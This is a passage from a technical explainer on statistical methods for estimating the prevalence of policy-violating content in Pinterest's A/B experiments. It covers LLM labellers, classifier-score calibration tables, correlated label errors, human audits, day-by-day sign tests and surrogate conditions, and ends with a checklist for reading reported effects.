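| Its scores are unrelated to the LLM's errors | 78% | 96% | 0.89 points | 0.995 points |
| It gives the LLM's false positives high scores | 97% | 96% | 1.14 points | 0.995 points |
| It also gives the violations the LLM misses low scores | 97% | 86% | 1.14 points | 0.88 points |

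The proxy puts the control arm at 2.37% in all three rows, so its level does not reveal the problem, but the measured fall goes from 11% too small to 29% too large. The classifier in the last row is worse at finding violations than the one in the first row, yet it looks much better by the LLM's labels because it gives high scores to 97% of what the LLM flags instead of 78%.

Medical researchers have found the same problem when they evaluate a new test against an imperfect reference test. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* explains that the new test can look more accurate than it is if the two tests tend to be wrong about the same patients. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a numerical example in which a test that catches 80% of cases appears to catch 96% because its errors are moderately correlated with those of the reference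 test.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models wrongly accept the same false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are their false positive rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With rates of 10% and 5%, they share errors on 0.5% of false claims if the errors are independent and on up to 5% if they overlap completely.

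The possible range is much wider for rare errors. Suppose the classifier gives high scores to 1% of harmless views, and the LLM wrongly flags 0.1% of all harmless views. The LLM will flag 0.1% of the high-scoring harmless views if the two models' errors are independent, and 10% if every view it wrongly flags also has a high score. Its overall false positive rate is the same in both cases, so a platform can't tell from that rate alone whether the two models share errors.

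Models can share errors even when neither trained the other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found two LLMs from different companies with no publicly stated connection that gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to have more correlated errors. Choosing models from different families may not help much. In one set of tests by Gorbett and colleagues, doing so reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another set, that share rose slightly.

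Dobi and colleagues describe Pinterest's LLM labeller as independent of its enforcement models but do not describe those models' training data. Xu and colleagues suggest that a cheap open-source model could eventually supply the scores, with a more capable model calibrating them. They compare this to *knowledge distillation*, in which a small model learns from a large model's outputs. A platform that did this would need human labels in every bucket to check whether the small model had copied the large one's errors.

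### Which errors cancel in a difference

Some label errors do disappear when a platform subtracts the control arm's proxy from the treatment arm's.

| Label error | Absolute difference | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|
| Same false positive rate in all content | Mostly cancels | Shrinks, greatly for a rare harm |
| Same recall in all content | Shrinks in proportion to recall | Cancels if there are no false positives |
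| Error in a bucket that has the same share of both arms | Cancels | Remains in the control level |
| Error rates that differ between buckets whose shares change | Remains | Usually remains |
| Error rates that differ between arms | Remains | Remains |

The third row gives teams some protection against false alarms. If a product change doesn't alter the distribution of scores, the proxy will show no effect, however wrong the calibration table is.

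The absolute difference is also fairly robust to a new version of the LLM. In the first example, doubling the false positive rate from 0.5% to 1% in both buckets would raise the control arm's measured prevalence from 2.37% to 2.86%. The measured absolute fall would stay at 0.89 percentage points, but the relative fall would shrink from 37.6% to 31.0%. Absolute effects are therefore better for comparing a new experiment with an old one, provided the LLM's errors are about equally common at all scores.

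Errors can also cancel by luck. On MMLU-Pro's law questions, Mistral Large's raw verdicts overstated both models' accuracy by about 39 points, yet the estimated difference between the models was 2.5 points, close to the true 2.6. A judge that weak should have shrunk the difference to less than half a point if its error rates had been the same for both models. The rates happened to differ in a way that offset the shrinkage, and Fiedler warns that such agreement is fragile.

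### Building a corrected calibration table

A platform can correct the table instead of each experiment's result by applying prediction-powered inference to each bucket separately. People label a random sample of impressions in every bucket, including those the LLM cleared, and the platform adds the average difference (human label minus LLM label) to the bucket's entry, qₖ. Farahat uses the same approach for groups of job postings. The correction works even if the LLM's error rates differ between buckets.

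In the example with more false positives at high scores, the LLM's figure for the high bucket was 26%. Among 500 random impressions from that bucket, people would find about 40 false positives and 10 missed violations, so the correction is

(10 − 40) / 500 = −6 percentage points

and the corrected entry is the true 20%. Checking only the impressions that the LLM flagged would remove the false positives but not restore the missed violations, and would give 18%.

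With 500 checks in each bucket and plenty of LLM labels, the 95% interval for the treatment effect would be about ±0.14 points around the true fall of 0.995. The uncorrected estimate was wrong by 0.30 points, so the correction helps here despite adding uncertainty, though it might not if the bias were smaller. Baumann and colleagues found that statistical corrections reduced false discoveries to the intended rate but could raise the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

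Almost all the uncertainty about the effect comes from the high bucket. The variance of the difference between arms is

Σ (Δxₖ)² × Var(corrected qₖ)

where Δxₖ is the change in bucket k's share of impressions. Both buckets' shares change by 5 points, but errors are so rare in the low bucket that 500 checks would usually find none. A platform that mainly wants accurate treatment effects should therefore use most of its human labels in the buckets where LLM errors are common and experiments often change the share of impressions. If it wants an accurate overall level as well, it also needs to check the low bucket thoroughly, because that bucket has most of the impressions.

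The people checking the labels should not see the LLM's answer, the classifier's score or the arm. In Farahat's study, the relationship between pay and whether a reader labelled a job as remote was about three times as steep when the reader could see the salaries as when they were hidden. The evidence was only suggestive, but hiding the information takes little effort.

A corrected table still can't account for a treatment that changes the kind of content within a bucket. In the swimwear example, it would show a rise of 0.40 points, although true prevalence fell by 0.20 points. The platform could follow the approach of Linder and colleagues and give high-scoring swimwear its own row in the table, which would change the estimate to a fall of 0.06 points. That estimate has the right direction but is still too small, because the treatment also removed violations from the remaining high-scoring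 content, where the table uses the same violation rate with or without the treatment.

To measure that change, the platform would have to label impressions from the experiment itself. If people checked 200 LLM-flagged impressions from each arm, they would confirm about 69% in the control arm and 55% in the treatment arm. Confirmed violations would then make up 1.88% of the control arm's impressions and 1.70% of the treatment arm's, a difference of −0.18 percentage points with a 95% interval of about −0.46 to +0.10. That would be strong evidence that prevalence had not risen by 0.37 points, as the LLM's labels had suggested, but it would not be enough to establish that prevalence had fallen.

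## Auditing the proxy and reading an experiment

Pinterest checked the proxy by having the LLM label separate samples from the arms of three experiments. When the LLM reference showed a clear effect, the proxy showed one in the same direction. But in the experiment with the largest effects, the proxy overstated them by about half.

### Three experiments

Experiment A tested stronger filtering on a major recommendation surface. One treatment arm removed items that scored 0.70 or more for category 1, and the other removed items that scored 0.10 or more for category 2. Experiment B only changed the icon for hiding and reporting content in a web menu, so Pinterest expected no change in prevalence. Experiment C targeted a small subcategory of category 1, and Pinterest expected prevalence to fall slightly.

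The table gives 95% intervals in brackets and differences in percentage points. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the treatment had no effect.

| Experiment, category | Method | Control | Treatment | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, category 1 | LLM reference | 3.61% (3.40–3.82) | 2.91% (2.72–3.10) | −0.70 | 0.00 |
| A, category 1 | Proxy | 3.81% (3.67–3.95) | 2.78% (2.64–2.92) | −1.03 | 0.00 |
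| A, category 2 | LLM reference | 1.32% (1.20–1.43) | 1.01% (0.91–1.11) | −0.31 | 0.00 |
| A, category 2 | Proxy | 1.36% (1.20–1.52) | 0.87% (0.70–1.04) | −0.49 | 0.00 |
| B, category 1 | LLM reference | 3.44% (3.23–3.64) | 3.31% (3.11–3.51) | −0.13 | 0.38 |
| B, category 1 | Proxy | 3.39% (3.25–3.53) | 3.40% (3.26–3.53) | +0.01 | 0.95 |
| B, category 2 | LLM reference | 1.32% (1.19–1.45) | 1.40% (1.26–1.53) | +0.08 | 0.40 |
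| B, category 2 | Proxy | 1.39% (1.22–1.56) | 1.35% (1.18–1.52) | −0.04 | 0.67 |
| C, category 1 | LLM reference | 3.83% (3.69–3.96) | 3.67% (3.53–3.80) | −0.16 | 0.31 |
| C, category 1 | Proxy, daily average | – | – | −0.16 | near 0 |

Xu, Paek and colleagues (2026) warn in a footnote to *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing*, the first version of Pinterest's paper on the proxy, that the thresholds, prevalence values and statistics are illustrative and were modified for confidentiality. The figures are therefore weak evidence of the proxy's exact accuracy, and the changes may explain some of the inconsistencies below. One inconsistency is that the paper gives the reference's difference for category 2 in Experiment B as −0.07, although the levels imply about +0.08.

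Experiment B was an easy test for the proxy. A new icon doesn't change which posts the system recommends, so the two arms had almost the same distribution of scores and the proxy was bound to show almost no difference. The LLM reference was also too imprecise to rule out a modest change, because its margin of error for the difference was about 8% of prevalence in category 1 and 14% in category 2.

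### The overstated effects in Experiment A

The proxy's effect was 47% larger than the reference's in category 1 (1.03 points against 0.70) and 58% larger in category 2 (0.49 against 0.31). The two methods' effects therefore agree in sign but not closely in magnitude, although Xu and colleagues describe them as closely aligned in both. The proxy's estimate of 0.87% for category 2 in the treatment arm is also below the reference's 95% interval of 0.91–1.11%, although they write that every proxy estimate lies within the reference's interval.

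Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the proxy and the reference. Sampling error in the reference would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time in each category, and the proxy overstated the effect in both. The proxy's sampling error adds little to the gap because both arms use the same calibration table.

In both categories, the proxy was too high in the control arm and too low in the treatment arm. The paper does not explain why, so the following causes are conjecture.

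- **Replacement posts.** When a filter removes posts, the recommendation system fills the gaps, probably with posts on similar subjects, because the users' interests haven't changed. Some of these may belong to the category but have low scores. The low buckets in the treatment arm would then contain more of the category than the calibration table assumes.
- **A poor fit to this surface.** The table comes from the whole platform. If its entries for the high buckets were too high for this recommendation surface, the proxy would overstate both the control arm's prevalence and the effect of removing high-scoring items.
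- **A change over time.** The LLM's prompt, its version or the mix of content may have changed between the calibration sample and the samples from the experiment.

Category 2 provides some evidence for the first cause. Its filter left almost all impressions in the lowest bucket, so the proxy's estimate of 0.87% must be close to the table's entry for that bucket, while the LLM reference estimate was 1.01%. If the entry were too low for all traffic, it would also have lowered the control arm's estimate, but that estimate was slightly too high.

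Pinterest could test these explanations without new labels. The width of the reference's intervals suggests that the LLM labelled about 30,000 items or more per arm, and every item has a classifier score. Comparing the prevalence in each bucket of each arm with the table's entry for that bucket would show where the proxy went wrong.

### The 300 audits

Xu and colleagues also report roughly 300 audits of the proxy against the LLM reference. The proxy's estimate fell inside the reference's 95% interval in 92% of these audits, and the two methods' intervals overlapped in 96%.

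Even an unbiased proxy would fail some audits, because both estimates have sampling error. With intervals as wide as those for category 1 in Experiment A, an unbiased proxy's estimate would fall inside the reference's interval about 90% of the time, so 92% is a good result. The overlap figure is less reassuring, because the proxy's and reference's intervals should overlap more than 99% of the time. That would mean about two failures in 300 audits, and Pinterest had about 12. Some failures may have a common cause, such as one bad calibration table. We would also expect more failures if the proxy's intervals were usually much narrower than the reference's.

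Checking that the proxy and the reference agree on prevalence is a weak test of the proxy's estimate of the treatment effect. Category 1 in Experiment A passes both tests in both arms, yet the proxy's estimate of the effect is 47% larger than the estimate from the LLM's labels. The proxy's errors, 0.20 points in one arm and 0.13 points in the opposite direction in the other, are small relative to the reference's intervals, but they add up when the platform subtracts one arm's prevalence from the other's. A better audit would compare the proxy's difference between arms with the reference's difference.

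Xu and colleagues acknowledge that these audits also cannot detect label errors that the LLM and the proxy share. In the earlier swimwear example, an audit against the LLM would have confirmed the wrong sign.

### Human labels in each arm

Finding shared errors requires human judgments from both arms of an experiment. Neither Tian and colleagues nor Dobi and colleagues describe comparing the LLM's accuracy between arms.

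Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, shows how much a small difference in accuracy can matter. Schultzberg works at Spotify, the music-streaming company, and studies LLM judges that assess changes to AI products. In one example, a change raises the share of good answers from 63% to 65%. The judge recognises 90% of good answers from the old version but only 87% from the new one, perhaps because the new version writes in a different style. It wrongly approves 5% of bad answers from both. Its measured scores are

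old: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%

new: 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%

A true improvement of 2 points becomes a measured decline of 0.25 points. If the company knew only that the judge's recall and false positive rate each differed by at most 3 points between versions, the true effect could be anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2 points. With human labels from both versions, the company could estimate the judge's error rates for each and correct the result.

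A platform could start by reusing the human labels from the daily validation sample, weighting each item by its impressions in each arm. This would show whether items the LLM mislabels got a larger share of views in one arm. But a small arm might contain few of the sampled items, so an important decision needs its own audit.

That audit could work as follows:

1. The LLM labels a random sample of impressions from each arm.
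2. The platform divides each sample into impressions the LLM flagged, cleared impressions with high classifier scores, and cleared impressions with low scores.
3. People label a random part of each group without knowing the arm, the score or the LLM's answer.
4. For each arm, the platform multiplies the share of violations in each group by the group's share of impressions, and adds the results.
5. The difference between the arms' totals is the audited treatment effect.

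In the two-bucket example, the LLM has a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.5% in both buckets. With 30,000 LLM labels per arm and 500 human labels per group, the 95% interval would be roughly ±0.26 points around the true fall of 0.995 points. This takes 3,000 human labels, which would cost about $2,000 at Levi and colleagues' rate for videos. People would have to label about 18,000 random impressions per arm to get the same precision.

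The weak point is the group of cleared, low-scoring impressions, where violations are so rare that 500 checks would usually find none. Finding just one would raise the arm's estimate by about 0.18 points. Checking more of that group would make the result depend less on chance.

The audit also shows how to correct the proxy. For each impression, the *residual* is the trusted label (1 or 0) minus the probability the proxy gave it. Then

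corrected effect = proxy effect + average residual in treatment − average residual in control

In Experiment A, with the LLM's labels as the trusted labels, the average residuals for category 1 were +0.13 points in the treatment arm and −0.20 in the control arm. The corrected effect is −1.03 + 0.13 + 0.20 = −0.70, the same as the LLM reference's estimate. With human labels instead, we could use the same formula to check the LLM as well.

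Landesberg and Narayan use residuals as a pass-or-fail test. If the average residual for a new chatbot configuration is significantly different from zero, they either recalibrate with data from that configuration or decline to report its absolute quality. For a treatment effect, the difference between the arms' average residuals matters more. If the proxy is 0.2 points too high in both arms, the errors cancel when one arm is subtracted from the other.

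### Calibration error in a difference

The calibration table also has random error, because it comes from a limited number of LLM labels. According to Xu and colleagues, this error accounts for most of the uncertainty about an arm's prevalence. They calculate an arm's variance as

Σ xₖ² Var(qₖ)

where xₖ is bucket k's share of the arm's impressions and qₖ is its entry in the table. If we treated the two arms' errors as independent, we would add their variances. But both arms use the same table, so an entry that is too high by chance is too high in both. As with the corrected table, the variance of the difference therefore depends on Δxₖ, the change in each bucket's share:

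Σ (Δxₖ)² Var(qₖ)

The next table uses the original two-bucket example, in which prevalence is 0.1% in the low bucket and 20% in the high one. The LLM has labelled 5,000 random impressions in each bucket.

| High bucket's share, control to treatment | Effect | 95% margin, treating errors as independent | 95% margin, one shared table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 5% | −0.995 points | ±0.17 | ±0.056 |
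| 10% to 9.5% | −0.0995 points | ±0.19 | ±0.0056 |

The second treatment lowers prevalence by about 5%, a typical size for a useful product change. The independent calculation would give this effect a p-value of about 0.30, so it would look insignificant. With the shared table, the calibration error is only about 6% of the effect. The p-values for the proxy in Experiment B roughly match the independent calculation, so they are probably too high because they overstate calibration error.

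With two buckets, the effect is Δx × (q_high − q_low), so calibration error can change its size but not its sign, unless the table ranks the two buckets in the wrong order. With ten buckets, a treatment can raise some shares and lower others, so errors in several entries could change the sign of a small effect.

The formula covers only the random error in the table. It leaves out label errors and the chance that random assignment gave one arm more users who like the category. Suppose each arm has 200,000 users with equal numbers of impressions, and the high bucket's share of a user's impressions has a standard deviation of 15 points across users. Chance differences between the arms would then add a margin of about ±0.019 points to the effect, more than three times the calibration margin for the smaller treatment. With 20,000 users per arm, this margin would be about ±0.059 points.

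### The daily sign test

Xu and colleagues introduced a day-by-day method because small but real effects often looked insignificant when they compared the arms' levels. They calculate the proxy's difference between the arms for each day of an experiment, using one fixed calibration table, then count the days with a positive difference and the days with a negative one. If the treatment had no effect and the days were independent, each sign would be equally likely.

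| Result | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 days with the same sign | 0.063 |
| 8 of 10 days | 0.109 |
| 9 of 10 days | 0.021 |
| 10 of 10 days | 0.002 |

The last value is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, because the ten days could all be positive or all be negative. Pinterest requires at least ten days of data.

Experiment C shows the method's appeal. The fall measured with the LLM reference was 0.16 points, which was not statistically significant. The proxy's daily differences also averaged −0.16 points, about 4% of prevalence, but they were consistently negative, with a p-value close to zero.

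The LLM's result in Experiment C was probably stronger than the paper suggests. The printed intervals imply a standard error of about 0.10 points for the difference, which gives a p-value of about 0.10, not the paper's 0.31. Xu and colleagues also note that the arms' intervals overlap, but overlap doesn't show that a difference is insignificant. Two equally wide 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006.

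The exact match between the two methods is weak evidence of accuracy, because the reference's 95% interval for the effect runs from −0.35 to +0.03 points. If the proxy had overstated the fall by half, as in Experiment A, the true figure would be about −0.11, which is also well inside that interval. The proxy could equally have understated the fall, since a treatment that removes only posts in the category also lowers the prevalence within each bucket, which the fixed table does not reflect.

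As a check, Xu and colleagues applied the daily method to Experiment B and got p-values of about 0.75 and 0.25. Both are reassuring, but two results are too few to estimate how often the method raises false alarms.

### Problems with counting days

The main problem with the sign test is that the same users return each day. Suppose the treatment has no effect, but by chance the treatment arm has slightly more users who like the category. The difference in the proxy between arms will tend to be positive every day, and the sign test will count each day as new evidence of an effect.

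This can make the p-value far too small. If half the variance of the daily difference comes from lasting differences between the two groups of users, and the rest is random variation that is independent from day to day, the chance that ten days all have the same sign is 2/11, or 18%, whereas the sign test would give 0.2%.

Popular posts can have a similar effect, because a post that stays popular for a week can influence each day's difference. Dobi and colleagues give a formula for how much correlation between days increases the variance of a seven-day average:

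1 + 2 Σ (1 − ℓ/7)ρ_ℓ

Here ρ_ℓ is the correlation between estimates ℓ days apart, and the sum runs from ℓ = 1 to 6. If the correlation is 0.5 for every pair of days, the variance is four times as large as it would be if the daily estimates were independent, and the margin of error is twice as large.

Another flaw in the interval that Pinterest reports with the test is that it measures how much individual days vary rather than how precisely Pinterest knows the average effect. It runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the daily differences, which with ten days is nearly the whole range. Suppose 14 independent days average −0.16 points with a standard deviation of 0.05. The percentile interval would be roughly −0.26 to −0.06, while a standard 95% interval for the average would be about −0.19 to −0.13. The percentile interval can also be too narrow, because a lasting difference between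 the groups shifts every daily difference by the same amount and so doesn't widen the interval.

A platform can avoid both problems by treating users as the independent units. For example, it could randomly divide each arm's users into 50 groups, calculate each group's average over the whole experiment, and use the variation between groups to estimate the margin of error. It could also compare the arms' proxy values from the week before the experiment, when any difference must come from chance.

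Running many tests also causes false alarms. If 100 of the roughly 250 arms that Pinterest measures each day are controls, the other 150 arms and six categories give 150 × 6 = 900 comparisons. If no treatment had any effect, about 45 of these would still have a p-value below 0.05, even with a valid test. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so the sign test would need 16 consecutive days of the same sign. Teams that check the results daily and stop when they become significant will have even more false alarms.

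The best way to measure the false alarm rate is to run A/A tests, which apply the whole procedure to pairs of groups that received the same product. Pinterest could create hundreds of these pairs by randomly splitting its control arms. About 5% of the tests should be significant at the 0.05 level, and a much higher share would mean that the reported p-values are too small.

None of these remedies removes label error. In the swimwear example, the proxy would show a rise on most or all days even though true prevalence fell. Ten days that all showed a rise would give a p-value of 0.002 for an effect in the wrong direction.

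### The surrogate conditions

According to Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* (2026), an experiment on real users measures the treatment effect by design, because random assignment makes the groups comparable. An experiment on LLM responses relies on the assumption that the surrogacy and comparability conditions hold. The proxy needs the same conditions.

Pinterest is in a better position than a company that uses an LLM in place of real users. Pinterest shows the posts to real people and randomly assigns those people to arms, so a change in the distribution of scores is direct evidence that what users saw changed. Pinterest needs the assumptions only to convert the change in scores into a change in prevalence.

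A platform can partly test the surrogacy condition on past experiments. Persson and colleagues compare the average human outcome in each arm with the average calibrated prediction, using data held out from calibration. A significant gap is evidence against the condition. In headline experiments, predictions from a linear calibration differed from the human results by 3.8 standard errors, while two more flexible methods passed the test.

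In one of Spotify's simulations, a calibration learned from two past treatments underestimated the effect of a third by 0.14, when the true effect was 0.72. Part of the new treatment's effect bypassed the surrogate, and the data from the past treatments contained no sign of this. Spotify concludes that the conditions are least credible for the most novel products, where replacing a human experiment would save the most.

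Schultzberg proposes a more direct test, checking whether effects on the proxy have predicted effects on the real outcome across many past experiments. He calls this *trial-level surrogacy* and proves that it can fail even when the surrogate fully explains the treatment effect within every experiment. For Pinterest, the test would mean plotting the proxy's effect against the labelled effect for each of a few hundred experiments. Experiments A, B and C supply only five such pairs.

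Two features of the data could distort such a comparison. First, noise makes the relationship look weaker than it is. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the surrogate's true effects explain 60% of the variation in the outcome's true effects, but a naive calculation gives 24%. Subtracting the known sampling variances largely corrects this.

Pooling different kinds of experiment can make a proxy look more predictive than it is. Schultzberg constructs an example with two types of product change. The surrogate predicts nothing within either type, but appears to explain 81% of the variation when he pools them. At Pinterest, strong filters lower both the proxy and the reference, while new icons change neither. A plot of both types of change would show a strong relationship even if the proxy could not predict which filters work better.

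Once teams rely on the proxy, they stop collecting the labels that would show whether it still works. Schultzberg recommends auditing a random fraction of decisions. If Pinterest labelled only the experiments that looked suspicious, it would miss errors in the ones that looked normal. Persson and colleagues' analysis of pilot studies suggests adding human checks when a wrong decision would have serious consequences or the treatment is unlike earlier ones.

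### A checklist for a reported effect

1. Find out who labelled what. An effect from the proxy alone is weaker evidence than one from LLM labels in each arm, and human labels in each arm are stronger still.
2. Look at the bucket shares in both arms. If they are nearly the same, the proxy could not have detected a change within the buckets.
3. Consider whether the treatment could change the kind of content within a bucket. Filters based on user reports, new recommendation models and rules aimed at one subcategory all could.
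4. Recalculate the p-value from the printed intervals. An interval's width divided by 3.92 gives the standard error for one arm. If the arms have separate labelled samples, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squares.
5. Ask for an interval around the average effect that treats users, not days, as the independent units.
6. Ask how many arms and categories the team tested, and whether it chose the end date before seeing the results.
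7. Check that the LLM, prompt, policy, classifier and calibration table stayed the same throughout.
8. Read the absolute change alongside the percentage, since false positives distort the two differently.
9. Before a costly or irreversible decision, have people label a sample from both arms and compare the proxy's average error in each.
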